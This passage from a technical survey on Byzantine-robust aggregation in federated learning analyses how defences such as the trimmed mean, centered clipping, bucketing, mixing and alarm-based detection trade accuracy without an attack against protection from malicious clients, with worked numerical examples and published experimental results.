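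Later bounds also depend on the quality of the aggregator. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* proves that, for some problem and some aggregator whose guarantee has looseness constant $\rho$, the gradient can't fall below the order of $\sqrt{\rho\,\delta}\,\zeta$. *Fixing by Mixing* gives an upper bound of similar form, $4\kappa\zeta^2$ on the final squared gradient, where $\kappa$ is the aggregator's coefficient. This matches the order $\delta\zeta^2$ if $\kappa$ shrinks in proportion to $f/n$. For the median, the geometric median and Krum, $\kappa$ doesn't shrink this way, so these rules can have a needlessly high error when attackers are few.

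### Looking for better evidence than the updates' positions

The argument from two identical situations fails if the server can find evidence that distinguishes them. In *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, Raynal and Troncoso (2024) examined the two kinds of evidence that most robust aggregators use and concluded that neither removes the risk of manipulation without also preventing learning.

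Most rules evaluate an update by its distance from a reference point, such as the other clients' updates or the participant's own. Honest updates that contain new information lie some way from the reference, so learning from them requires accepting updates at that distance. An attacker can then send a harmful update that is equally far away. In the ten-client example, a server must accept values 10 away from the majority to learn from the two clients at 10, which lets an attacker send −10. Raynal and Troncoso therefore argue that a distance-based rule permits manipulation of the same order of magnitude as the learning it permits.

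Other rules judge an update by how it affects the model's performance. One of them measures the model's error rate on test data with and without each update, and rejects the $f$ updates that raise the error most. This could work well for someone with plenty of representative data. But a hospital that has never treated a certain disease can't measure whether an update improves the model's diagnosis of it, while a hospital that has treated many cases can, but has little to gain from the update. Raynal and Troncoso proved that the better a participant can judge updates, the less it can learn from others.

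Their standard is demanding because it counts any opening for manipulation as a failure, including attacks on a few chosen inputs. They accept that this risk may be tolerable in advertising but not in health care or self-driving cars. The argument about behaviour also depends on the server having little data with which to judge clients. Some methods give the server its own representative sample, which can help it distinguish an unusual client from a malicious one. Chen and colleagues point out that this isn't always possible, because such a sample may resemble the clients' private data.

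### Updates on which the bound is loose

In a summary of their paper for general readers, Yang and colleagues write that worst-case performance without an attack is "inevitably degraded". The bound shows only that bad sets of updates exist for every robust rule. In the proof, these sets have a closely agreeing majority and $f$ outliers all on the same side.

If the outliers lie on both sides of the mean, the error can be zero. Suppose two clients send −10, six send 0 and two send 10. The variance is 40, two and a half times as large as before, but the trimmed mean with $f = 2$ returns 0, which is the true mean. So a large $\zeta^2$ doesn't by itself mean that a robust aggregator will lose accuracy.

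Some disagreement within the majority also loosens the bound. Suppose the eight clients still average 0 but have a standard deviation of 1. An $(f, \kappa)$-robust rule no longer has to return exactly 0, only a value within $\sqrt\kappa$ of it. With $\kappa = 1$ it may return 1, which halves the error if all ten clients are honest. With $\kappa = 4$ this part of the guarantee allows the true mean of 2. The proof establishes the full error only when the outliers are far from the other clients relative to those clients' spread.

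The error bound is a multiple of the variance, so it is small when clients' updates are similar. Chen and colleagues found this pattern with the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10. With 16 honest clients, setting the trimmed mean to tolerate seven attackers lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points when the clients' data differed greatly, but by only 2.4 points when their data were nearly alike.

The aggregator with the best worst-case ratio isn't always the best on a given set of updates. Suppose the model has ten weights and each of ten clients updates a different one, so client $k$ sends 1 in entry $k$ and 0 everywhere else. The mean is 0.1 in every entry. The geometric median returns the same vector by symmetry, although its worst-case ratio is the highest of the exact values in the table. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean return 0 in every entry, because each entry has nine zeros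 and a single 1.

The squared error of the trimmed mean here is a ninth of the variance, well below its worst case of a quarter for $f = 2$. But the output is zero, so the model doesn't change in that round. When clients' updates point in different directions, their mean is small compared with the differences between them, so an error that is small relative to the variance can cancel the whole step.

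How often real updates resemble the worst case depends on why clients' data differ. Rare classes produce updates close to the worst case, as in the earlier example with photos of ships.

### When one model fits every client

The floor assumes that clients still disagree at the best model, but a large neural network may fit all of their data at once. Karimireddy and colleagues used this to avoid their own lower bound. They replaced the fixed cap on heterogeneity with one that shrinks as training succeeds:

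$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\left\|\nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F(w)\right\|^2 \le B^2 \left\|\nabla F(w)\right\|^2 \quad \text{for every } w$$

where $H$ is again the set of honest clients. They proved that training then converges with no floor, even under attack, if

$$B^2 < \frac{1}{60\,c\,\delta}$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the aggregator. As the model improves, the honest clients' gradients come together, so a robust rule becomes more precise and an attacker has less disagreement to hide in. This works only if the aggregator's error shrinks along with the variance, as it does for every $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule.

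The condition is strict. If a tenth of the clients are Byzantine and $c$ is 1, $B^2$ must be below 1/6, so the variance between clients can't exceed a sixth of the squared length of their mean gradient. Without attackers the requirement is milder. In the earlier inequality for one step, the squared error is now at most $\kappa_0 B^2\|\nabla F\|^2$, and the loss keeps falling as long as $\kappa_0 B^2$ is below 1. For the trimmed mean this means

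$$B^2 < \frac{n-f}{f}$$

With ten clients and $f = 2$, the limit is 4.

A robust aggregator can lose accuracy even when one model fits every client. Suppose two clients have the loss $(x-10)^2/2$, and the other eight have a loss of zero whatever $x$ is. The model $x = 10$ is perfect for all ten. But if training starts at 0, eight clients send a gradient of 0 and two send −10, so the trimmed mean returns 0 and the model never moves. Here $B^2$ is 4. If the eight clients instead have the loss $(x-10)^2/8$, their gradients have the same sign as the other two clients' and are a quarter of the size. $B^2$ drops to about 0.56, and the trimmed mean reaches 10 at five eighths of the plain mean's speed.

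Many problems will lie between a fixed disagreement and one that vanishes. If the variance is at most $\zeta^2 + B^2\|\nabla F\|^2$, the same calculation caps the long-run average squared gradient at

$$\frac{\kappa_0\,\zeta^2}{1 - \kappa_0 B^2}$$

so a larger $B^2$ raises the limit even when $\zeta^2$ stays the same. With $\kappa_0 = 1/3$, going from $B^2 = 0$ to $B^2 = 1.5$ doubles it. A simulation in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* agrees. It used a one-dimensional problem with only honest clients and an artificial aggregator whose squared error was always exactly $\kappa$ times the variance, and the final error grew with $B^2$ when $\kappa$ and $\zeta$ were fixed. Since the aggregator was designed to make the largest error its coefficient allows, the simulation supports the formula but doesn't show how common such errors are.

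Enlarging a network can lower $B^2$, but it can't guarantee a small $B^2$ when clients have very different data. Karimireddy and colleagues think that most realistic models are large enough for all the clients' gradients to reach zero at the same model, and their measured $B^2$ fell when they enlarged their network. But in the example of ten clients whose losses each depend on a different weight, $B^2$ is 9, more than twice the limit for a trimmed mean with $f = 2$, even if a single model would suit all ten perfectly.

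## How do some robust aggregators match averaging without an attack?

The lower bound on no-attack error applies to aggregators that must return the exact answer whenever $n-f$ clients agree. Centered clipping with a fixed radius doesn't meet that requirement, because it limits how far each client can pull the result but never ignores a client entirely. It lost no accuracy on the MNIST digits sorted by class, while Krum and the two medians lost between 9 and 18 percentage points.

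### Centered clipping

In that experiment, Karimireddy and colleagues measured accuracies of 98.78 ± 0.06% for centered clipping and 98.75 ± 0.02% for the mean. The difference of 0.03 points is smaller than its standard error of about 0.04 over three runs. With similar data the accuracies were 98.78% and 98.79%, so the two rules tied on both data splits.

The simplest explanation is that the server hardly clipped anything, so the rule was effectively the plain mean. The researchers used a radius of $\tau = 10$, which is probably larger than the norm of most honest gradients of a small digit classifier. When they averaged clients in pairs before clipping, centered clipping scored 98.75 ± 0.02% and the mean 98.74 ± 0.02%, as expected if the two rules nearly always gave the same output. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about accuracy with a radius small enough to stop a strong attack.

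A tighter clipping radius splits the unavoidable error between the case where the outlying clients are honest and the case where they are Byzantine. In the lower-bound example, eight clients are at 0 and two are at 10. Clipping at radius 5 around 0 returns 1. The correct average is 2 if the two outlying clients are honest and 0 if they are Byzantine, so the error is 1 in both cases.

The same thing happens over a whole training run. Let eight clients have the loss $x^2/2$ and two have $(x-10)^2/2$, and keep the centre at 0. Training stops where

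$$0.8\,x = 0.2\,\min(\tau,\ 10 - x)$$

The model therefore ends at $\tau/4$ for any radius up to 8, and at the true optimum, 2, for any larger radius. If the two clients are Byzantine, they can push the model to $\tau/4$ but no farther.

| Rule | Extra loss, all ten honest | Largest extra loss, two Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Centered clipping, $\tau = 2$ | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| Centered clipping, $\tau = 5$ | 0.28 | 0.78 |
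| Centered clipping, $\tau = 8$ | 0 | 2 |
| Centered clipping, $\tau = 20$ | 0 | 12.5 |
| Trimmed mean, $f = 2$ | 2 | 0 |
| Plain mean | 0 | unlimited |

A radius of 8 doesn't reduce accuracy when there is no attack, and it still limits the damage when there is one. But the server can only choose 8 if it knows how far apart honest clients are.

With a fixed radius, the largest error under attack depends on the radius, no matter how closely the honest clients agree. The error of an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule must instead shrink with the variance among honest clients.

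Adaptive clipping, in which the server sets the radius from the updates, can reintroduce the loss. In this example, the median distance from the centre is 0, so a server that uses it as the radius ignores the two outlying clients, as the trimmed mean does. Any adaptive rule that meets the $(f,\kappa)$ definition is subject to the same bound.

Karimireddy and colleagues say that how to choose the radius automatically is an important open question. The right value depends on the training settings. In the software library PyTorch, for example, momentum adds up past gradients instead of averaging them, so updates grow longer as momentum increases. They therefore multiplied the radius by ten when they used momentum of 0.9. If a suitable radius is hard to find, they recommend the geometric median with momentum and a step called bucketing.

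### Averaging random groups first

In bucketing, the server shuffles the clients each round, divides them into groups of $s$, averages the updates within each group, and passes these averages to the median, Krum or another aggregation rule.

In the earlier example, 51 of the 101 clients hold −1 and 50 hold +1, so the median is −1 although the mean is about −0.01. If the server pairs the clients at random and averages each pair, about half of the pairs contain one of each and average to 0, while the rest split between −1 and +1. The median of these averages is almost certainly 0, because pairing creates values between the two groups, where the mean lies.

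Karimireddy and colleagues proved that bucketing divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by $s$. Because the groups change every round, a client whose update has no influence in one round may have influence in the next.

The table gives test accuracy on the unbalanced digits without attackers, when the server averages clients in pairs first.

| Aggregator | Similar data | Different data | Gain from pairing on different data |
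|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.80 ± 0.10 | 98.74 ± 0.02 | none |
| Geometric median | 98.75 ± 0.14 | 97.34 ± 0.58 | 14.7 |
| Median | 98.26 ± 0.22 | 95.59 ± 0.89 | 15.2 |
| Krum | 98.35 ± 0.20 | 93.27 ± 0.10 | 3.4 |

With similar data, the geometric median now ties with the mean. With different data it still trails by 1.4 points, about four standard errors, and the median and Krum trail by more. The unbalanced test set also hides part of the remaining loss. A model that recognised only the five most common digits would score about 97%, so a model that scores 97.34% may not have learned the rare ones.

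Pairing can't help when too few clients have unusual data. Pairing the ten clients at 0 and 10 produces at most two pairs out of five that contain a 10, so the median of the pair averages is still 0.

Grouping clients improves accuracy but weakens protection, because one Byzantine client contaminates its whole group. With 20 clients, the median tolerates nine attackers. Pairing the clients leaves ten groups, and the median tolerates only four bad groups, so it can safely handle at most four attackers. In general, groups of $s$ can multiply the contaminated share by $s$.

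*Fixing by Mixing* also objects that bucketing's random grouping reduces the variance only on average and harms the worst case. In its MNIST test with 13 honest clients, four Byzantine clients and data that differed greatly between clients, the geometric median's lowest accuracy across five attacks was 57.9% without bucketing and 39.8% with it.

### Mixing each update with its neighbours

The same paper's alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no randomness. The server replaces each update by the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, counting the update itself:

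$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j \in N_i} u_j$$

where $N_i$ is that set of updates. It then applies a robust rule to the $y_i$. In the test just described, this raised the geometric median's lowest accuracy to 75.3%.

When $f = 0$, every $y_i$ is the mean of all the updates, so the median, the geometric median and Krum all return the exact mean, which none of them does when applied directly to the updates.

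For small $f$, the result stays close to the mean. With the 101 clients at −1 and +1 and $f = 10$, each client at −1 averages the 51 values of −1 with 40 values of +1 and gets −0.12. The median of the mixed values is also −0.12, so its error is 0.11, compared with 0.99 without mixing.

The loss grows with $f$, much as it does for the trimmed mean. In the example with 20 clients, the three with photos of ships send 1 and the others send 0, so the true mean is 0.15 and the unmixed median is 0. After mixing, the median is 0.11 for $f = 1$, 0.06 for $f = 2$ and 0 for $f = 3$. The trimmed mean gives the same values to two decimal places.

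*Fixing by Mixing* proves that if a rule has robustness coefficient $\kappa$, then mixing first gives a coefficient of at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa + 1)$$

For the median with 20 clients and $f = 1$, this lowers the proven limit from about 4.5 to 2.3. With $f = 5$, the formula gives 27, worse than the limit of 9 for the median alone. The formula has the right order when $f/n$ is small, but its constant is too large to be useful when the server prepares for many attackers.

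In the paper's main MNIST results, the closest test to a no-attack setting is an attack in which the four Byzantine clients copy an honest client. With mixing, four rules reached between 96.0% and 97.7% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the plain mean without attackers. All four scored lower than the mean, but by no more than about 1.5 standard errors over five seeds. Without mixing, the median reached only 64%. These figures are the best accuracy at any point in a run.

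The server must compare every pair of updates, as it does for Krum. This takes little compute with 17 clients, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients.

### Multi-Krum with more clients in the average

Multi-Krum moves from one client's update towards the mean as the server averages more updates ($m$). Bareilles and colleagues proved an upper limit on Multi-Krum's robustness coefficient that only partly reflects this shift. With 100 clients and $f = 10$, the limit stays at 6.6 for $m$ up to 38, then falls to 2.6 at $m = 90$, the largest value the theorem covers. The true coefficient at $m = 90$ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.6.

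Because the theorem also covers attacks, its limit is loose when there are none. At $f = 0$ and $m = n$, the limit is 1, although the rule is then the plain mean and has no error.

A short calculation gives a better limit for the case without attackers. Suppose the server averages $m$ honest clients and drops the other $n-m$, and let $D$ be the difference between the means of the two groups. The output is then $\frac{n-m}{n}\|D\|$ away from the mean of all clients. Two groups this far apart have a variance of at least $\frac{m(n-m)}{n^2}\|D\|^2$, so

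$$\frac{\text{squared error}}{\text{variance}} \le \frac{n-m}{m}$$

With 100 clients, the limit is 1 at $m = 50$, 0.11 at $m = 90$ and 0 at $m = 100$. At $m = n-f$, the limit equals $f/(n-f)$. Without attackers, no robust rule can have a lower worst case, and Multi-Krum with this setting has the same worst-case guarantee as the trimmed mean.

The calculation applies to any method that gives $n-f$ clients equal weight, regardless of how it chooses them. Because the limit is relative to the variance, it is also consistent with Multi-Krum's mixed results in experiments, where it nearly matched averaging on similar data but lost almost 8 points in the quantum study.

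### Guarantees that return the exact mean

The bucketing paper's definition of robustness, which requires the exact mean when no client is Byzantine, closely follows the one that Karimireddy and colleagues used when they introduced centered clipping:

$$\mathbb{E}\left\| A(u_1,\dots,u_n) - \bar u_H \right\|^2 \le c\,\delta\,\rho^2$$

Here $\bar u_H$ is the mean of the honest updates, $\rho^2$ is an upper bound on the expected squared distance between any two of them, $\delta$ is the Byzantine share, and $c$ is a constant. At $\delta = 0$ the right side is zero, so the output must equal $\bar u_H$.

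This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the server sets $\delta$, and $\delta = 0$ corresponds to $f = 0, $ where the bound is also zero. If the server sets $\delta = 0.2$ and nobody attacks, the guarantee still allows a squared error of up to $0.2\,c\,\rho^2$.

No robust aggregator can always return the exact mean when all clients are honest unless it knows $\delta$. Any $n$ vectors could come from honest clients, so without $\delta$ the aggregator would have to return the mean for every input, and a single attacker could then control the result.

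Centered clipping shows how knowledge of $\delta$ enters. Suppose the centre is the honest mean and the honest updates have variance $\sigma^2$. An honest update at distance $r$ from the centre loses at most $r^2/(4\tau)$ of its length through clipping, so clipping honest clients shifts the output by at most $\sigma^2/(4\tau)$. The attackers shift it by at most $\delta\tau$. The total error is at most

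$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4\tau} + \delta\,\tau$$

This is smallest at $\tau = \sigma/(2\sqrt\delta)$, where the squared error is at most $\delta\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ is 1, the best radius is 1.6 for a Byzantine share of 10% and 5 for a share of 1%. As the share goes to zero, the radius grows without limit and the rule becomes the plain mean.

The published theorem doesn't assume that the server already knows the honest mean, and its constant is much larger. After enough passes, the squared error is at most about $4000\,\delta\rho^2$. Even for a Byzantine share of 1%, this bound is forty times the squared distance between two honest updates. The theorem therefore shows how the error scales with $\delta$ but gives no useful estimate of how large the error is.

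In bucketing, the theory sets the group size $s$ to the largest share of attackers that the underlying rule can tolerate, divided by $\delta$ and rounded down. For the geometric median, this gives groups of four at $\delta = 0.1$ and groups of 49 at $\delta = 0.01$. The experiments without attackers used groups of two, so the remaining gaps of 1.4 to 5.5 points are accuracy lost by guarding against attackers that were not present.

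### Trusted data and reported losses

FLTrust, a well-known method, was explicitly designed to match FedAvg's accuracy when there is no attack. The server computes its own update on a small trusted data set, rescales every client's update to the length of its own, and takes a weighted average of the rescaled updates. A client gets more weight the closer its update's direction is to the server's, and no weight if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

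The result depends heavily on the trusted data. In the example with losses centred at 0 and 10, the model has a single weight, so an update can only point in the same direction as the server's or the opposite one. After rescaling, every update that counts is identical to the server's. If the server's sample represents all ten clients, training ends at the right answer, 2. If it represents only the eight clients at 0, training ends at 0, and the other two have no effect on the result. With many weights, the clients do contribute directions of their own, but the server's data still determines which updates count.

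In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) share the privacy concern about such data and add that a server can rarely know how its clients' data are distributed.

FedLAW gets its extra information from the clients. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) learn the clients' weights in the average along with the model. The server sends out a trial model, and each client replies with its loss and gradient on that model. The server then shifts weight towards clients whose losses are low and whose gradients agree with the current average. This requires two exchanges per training step, although Parsa and colleagues report that faster progress offsets much of the added communication.

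FedLAW chooses the client weights and the model together to minimise the weighted loss, and gives nonzero weight to at most a set number of clients. If that number is $n-f$, at least $f$ clients get zero weight in every round, whether or not anyone attacks. In the example, if only eight of the ten clients can have nonzero weight, the loss is lowest when FedLAW chooses the eight clients at 0 and ignores the two at 10. Low loss is a sensible criterion when attackers have false labels, but honest clients with rare classes can also have high losses.

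In the main experiments, between 10% and 40% of the 200 clients are malicious, so the results don't measure accuracy without an attack. However, the method can exclude honest clients. In one of the hardest tests, on CIFAR-10 with 80 attackers and data that differed greatly between clients, the reported detection rates imply that it wrongly excluded about 13 of the 120 honest clients.

### Estimating who is honest

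Another approach is to estimate the number of attackers from the updates. Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, give each client a probability $\pi_i$ of being honest and use these probabilities as weights. The server computes the weighted mean, measures the spread of the updates around it, revises the probabilities, and repeats:

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{1}{p_i}\right)^{-1}$$

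Here $\varepsilon$ is the estimated share of attackers, 1 minus the average of the $\pi_i$, and $p_i$ is a Gaussian density that decreases with client $i$'s distance from the weighted mean. If $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, every client gets full weight and the result is the plain mean.

The published pseudocode starts every $\pi_i$ at exactly 1. This makes $\varepsilon$ 0, so the formula leaves every probability at 1 and the server returns the plain mean even during an attack. The method resisted attacks in the experiments, so the code used there presumably starts from different values.

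Karakulev and colleagues prove a robustness guarantee for a related problem in which the server knows $f$ and picks the $n-f$ clients with the smallest variance. In the ten-client example, that method picks the eight zeros and loses as much accuracy as the trimmed mean. The proof doesn't cover the version that estimates the number of attackers, so it doesn't show whether that version avoids the loss.

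In the paper's tests without attackers, on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, robust aggregation had the same reported level of accuracy as FedAvg. The class skew within clients was fairly mild, since two random examples from one client had only about a 0.18 chance of sharing a class in one data split and 0.25 in the other.

Matching FedAvg's accuracy on these splits may not be hard. When a fifth of the clients planted a hidden weakness in the model, an attack that barely affects ordinary accuracy, FedAvg scored 92% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The Bayesian method, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Multi-Krum all scored 91%.

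### Adding copies of one client's update

Fang and colleagues' own method, FoundationFL, needs neither trusted data nor reported losses. In each round, the server takes the largest and smallest value of each entry across the clients' updates to form two extreme vectors. It picks the update that is farthest from the nearer of these two vectors and adds copies of it, typically half as many as there are clients. It then applies the trimmed mean or the median to the original updates and the copies together.

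The table gives test errors, in percent, when there is no attack. HAR contains movement data from the phones of 30 people, and Purchase contains shopping records divided among 40 clients. Each of the two image collections was divided among 100 clients with moderately different mixtures of classes.

| Data | FedAvg | Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean with copies | Median | Median with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
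| MNIST | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18 | 21 | 18 | 23 | 18 |
| HAR | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Purchase | 17 | 21 | 17 | 23 | 18 |

The copies removed nearly all of the measured accuracy loss, which was as large as 6 percentage points for the median on Purchase. But Fang and colleagues round errors to whole percentage points and don't report how much results vary between runs, so two methods with the same reported error could differ by almost a point.

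This works surprisingly well, given that the output can be close to a single client's update. With 100 clients and 50 copies of one client's update, the median equals that client's value in every entry where the client ranks between 26th and 75th. Krum also outputs a single client's update, and it lost far more accuracy in other studies. The convergence proof doesn't explain the result, because it assumes the server generates the added updates from its own clean data.

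One possible explanation is that the selection counteracts the median's bias. When the model has a single weight, the server copies the client nearest the midpoint between the two extremes. If the updates have a long tail on one side, both this midpoint and the mean tend to lie on the tail's side of the median. For example, if five honest clients are at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the midpoint is 5.5, so the server copies the client at 4. Adding two copies moves the median from 3 to 4, which is the mean of the original five.

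An attacker can exploit the same mechanism by moving one of the extremes. If the fifth client is Byzantine and sends 1,000, the server still copies the client at 4 and returns 4. The mean of the honest clients is 2.5, so the error is 1.5, three times that of the ordinary median.

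## How should a server choose when it does not know whether it will be attacked?

A server should weigh the accuracy a defence loses when nobody attacks against the accuracy it saves when somebody does, given how likely an attack is. If clients hold similar data, a good defence loses so little accuracy that it is worth using even when attacks are rare. If their data differ greatly, the same defence may be worth using only when the chance of an attack is above one in four.

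### Guessing the number of attackers

Setting $f$ too low is usually a worse mistake than setting it too high. Chen and colleagues proved in their 2025 paper on estimating the number of Byzantine clients that the error can be unlimited if $f$ is below $b$. For example, suppose two of 20 clients are Byzantine and both send a million in some entry, but the server uses the trimmed mean with $f = 1$. The rule drops one of the two values and averages the other with 17 honest ones, so the output is too high by about 55,000.

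If $f$ is at least $b$, the error has a limit, but the limit rises with $f$. With 20 clients and two attackers, the lower bound on the robustness coefficient, $f/(n-b-f)$, is 0.125 for $f = 2$, 0.38 for $f = 5$ and 1 for $f = 9$. Chen and colleagues showed that Krum, applied after nearest-neighbour mixing, comes within a factor of 84 of this bound.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment with the trimmed mean and 16 clients also included runs with four attackers. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

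| $f$ | Different data, no attackers | Different data, four attackers | Similar data, no attackers | Similar data, four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61 | 10.01 | 80.24 | 10.01 |
| 1 | 62.28 | 12.85 | 79.45 | 10.00 |
| 3 | 51.87 | 11.46 | 78.28 | 25.70 |
| 4 | 48.47 | 54.58 | 77.93 | 75.80 |
| 7 | 43.38 | 43.69 | 77.87 | 74.02 |

When four clients attacked and the clients' data differed, setting $f$ one too low lowered accuracy by 43 points compared with the right value, and setting it three too high lowered it by 11. With similar data, the same mistakes lowered accuracy by 50 and 2 points. The attackers sent random noise, which the trimmed mean removes easily once $f$ is high enough, so a subtler attack might leave less difference between the rows.

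With different data and $f = 4$, the model was more accurate with four attackers than with none, possibly because the attackers' noise usually falls at the ends of each sorted list. The rule then drops about four of the 12 honest values, whereas without attackers it drops eight of 16.

Choosing $f$ is harder when the server samples clients, because the number of attackers changes from round to round. Suppose ten of 100 clients are attackers and the server picks ten clients per round. On average it picks one attacker, but it picks four or more in about 0.8% of rounds. Over 100 rounds, a server that sets $f = 3$ therefore has a 56% chance of picking too many attackers at least once. With $f = 4$, the largest value possible with ten clients, the chance is still about 6%.

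### Estimating the number during training

A server could avoid guessing $b$ by estimating it from the updates in each round. Yang and Imam (2025), in *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, do this with a variant of Krum called ArKrum. For each client, the server sorts the squared distances to the other clients' updates and looks for a jump by finding the split that leaves the distances on each side as close as possible to their own average. It counts the clients beyond the split as Byzantine.

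If five clients send the updates 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the squared distances from 3 to the others are 1, 1, 4 and 49. The best split lies between 4 and 49, so the server estimates that there is one attacker. It would make the same estimate if the client that sent 10 were honest, because the jump shows only that this client's update is far from the rest.

The method can also miss attackers. Suppose the honest clients send 2, 3 and 4, and two attackers send 10 and 1,000. From the client at 3, the squared distances are 1, 1, 49 and 994,009. The best split puts only the last distance on the far side, so the method estimates one attacker instead of two. Yang and Imam report that their earlier version tended to underestimate the number of attackers when some updates were extreme. ArKrum therefore first removes distances that lie farther above the median than the smallest distance lies below it.

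In tests where 48 of 100 clients were Byzantine, ArKrum was about as accurate as Krum and Multi-Krum in most cases, even though it had to estimate the number of Byzantine clients and the other two rules were given it. A high estimate helps in that setup, but when there are few or no attackers, the hard part is keeping the estimate low.

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, consider a server that knows neither the number of attackers nor their methods. The server chooses among several aggregators during training, aiming for good average accuracy without a disastrous worst case. These aggregators can include rules that need no estimate of $b$, such as the median and centered clipping.

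### Defences that wait for an alarm

A server can also use the plain mean until something looks wrong. In *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2023) propose a two-stage method for this called CustodianFL. They argue that attacks are infrequent in real systems, so a defence should not interfere with training in rounds without an attack.

In the first stage, the server compares each client's new model with the previous shared model and with the model that the same client sent before. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors, using only the second-to-last layer to save time. If any cosine falls below a threshold, the second stage begins. The server then measures each client's distance from the previous shared model, computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances, and removes every client whose distance exceeds

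$$\mu + \lambda\sigma$$

If no cosine is too low, the server averages all the models as usual.

Comparing a client's model with its earlier ones should help honest clients with unusual data, because their models may be consistent from round to round. But an attacker who misbehaves from the start can be consistent too. In the first round, the server has no earlier models to compare, so it always runs the second stage.

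Han and colleagues call the removal step the three-sigma rule, but their default value of $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the distances of honest clients follow a normal distribution, about 31% of these clients lie above that cutoff, and a false alarm would remove them.

The cutoff has to be low because attackers raise both the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose six honest clients are at distance 0 and four attackers are at distance $D$. The mean is $0.4D$ and the standard deviation is about $0.52D$, so the attackers are only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, however large $D$ is. Even a single attacker among ten clients can never be more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a true three-sigma rule would never remove anyone.

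False alarms also become more frequent as more clients take part, because one suspicious client is enough to start the second stage. If each honest client has an independent 1% chance of looking suspicious in a round, the server gets a false alarm in about 10% of rounds with 10 clients and 63% with 100.

A high similarity threshold causes false alarms, and a low one misses attacks. In a test with four attackers among ten clients, Han and colleagues found that detection with a threshold of 0.5 was correct at least 93% of the time for every attack they tried. But a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and to turn a layer's weights that far from the shared model, a client has to change them by at least 87% of their length. Some of the tested attacks changed the weights drastically, for example by setting them all to zero. An attacker who hides small distortions within the normal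 spread of honest updates would be much less likely to be detected.

A server that relies on detecting attacks and otherwise uses the plain mean has no protection against an attack it misses. *FLAegis* (2025) therefore applies a robust aggregator even after removing the clients it has identified as malicious. This limits the damage from attackers who escape detection, but any accuracy the robust rule loses is then lost in every round. In the paper's tests, three other detectors made more mistakes as the number of attackers grew, both accepting malicious clients and rejecting honest ones.

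### Why an unusual honest client sets off the alarm

Detection methods need some description of a normal client. According to the survey by Raj P V and colleagues, a common approach assumes that honest updates vary but generally align with a reference model or pattern. *GShield* (2025) points out that simple distance-based detection assumes fairly uniform clients and becomes much less effective when their data differ. GShield instead learns the range of honest behaviour by grouping updates that point in similar directions and fitting a Gaussian to them.

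Han and colleagues note that honest models are harder to tell from malicious ones at the start of training. Honest models can vary widely then, because the clients' data differ and the shared model begins with random weights.

Some methods track a client's behaviour over time instead of its position. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, B and V P, 2026) has the server track how each client's loss changes from round to round and flag, but not exclude, clients whose loss stops moving or jumps suddenly. With handwritten digits divided unevenly among clients, the method reached 84% accuracy under attack, compared with 41% for FedAvg. But an honest client's loss may also stop falling if the shared model isn't learning that client's data, which is more likely when the data are rare.

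An alarm doesn't escape the lower bounds either, because it has to treat honest clients and attackers alike when they send the same updates.

### Premium and protection

*Rejection of Outliers* (Anscombe, 1960) considers a similar choice. A chemist who averages repeated measurements may want to discard one that lies far from the others, in case it comes from a mistake. Anscombe argued that a rule for discarding measurements is more like a householder's fire insurance than a significance test, which is how statisticians had treated such rules. He said that the choice of policy depends on the premium, how much protection the policy gives in a fire, and how much danger of fire there is.

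The premium of a robust rule is the percentage by which it raises the variance of the estimate, compared with the plain mean, when every measurement is good. Its protection is the reduction in squared error when some measurements are bad. Under Gaussian noise, the premium is 57% for the median and 6% for a trimmed mean that cuts a tenth of the values at each end.

Anscombe considered rejection rules that raise the variance by 1% or 2% when all the measurements are good. For a large sample whose spread is known, the 2% rule rejects measurements more than 3.14 standard deviations from the mean, which discards fewer than two in every 1,000 good measurements. If clients' data are alike, removing 31% of clients after a false alarm raises the variance for that round by about 45%. If false alarms happen in 7% of rounds, the average increase is about 3%, so even a severe filter can add fairly little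 variance on average if the server uses it only after an alarm.

The third question matters less if the answers to the first two are good. Anscombe observed that householders who know that fires happen don't worry much about the exact risk, as long as the insurance premium seems moderate and the protection good. Similarly, a server doesn't need a precise estimate of the risk of attack if it finds a defence that loses almost no accuracy when there is no attack.

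But Anscombe's theory assumes that variation is nearly normal with an occasional gross error, and that one bad measurement doesn't make others more likely. In federated learning, honest clients with different data may send updates that are far from normally distributed, and Byzantine clients can coordinate. Anscombe excluded the case where most of the variation is real, as with the yields of different fields, which resembles federated learning more closely. In that case the mean yield is what ought to be measured, and the median can't replace it.

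### A break-even calculation

Let $c$ be the premium in points of test accuracy, $g$ the protection in the same units, and $p$ the probability of an attack. The defence loses $c$ points with probability $1-p$ and gains $g$ points with probability $p$, so it pays on average if

$$p > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

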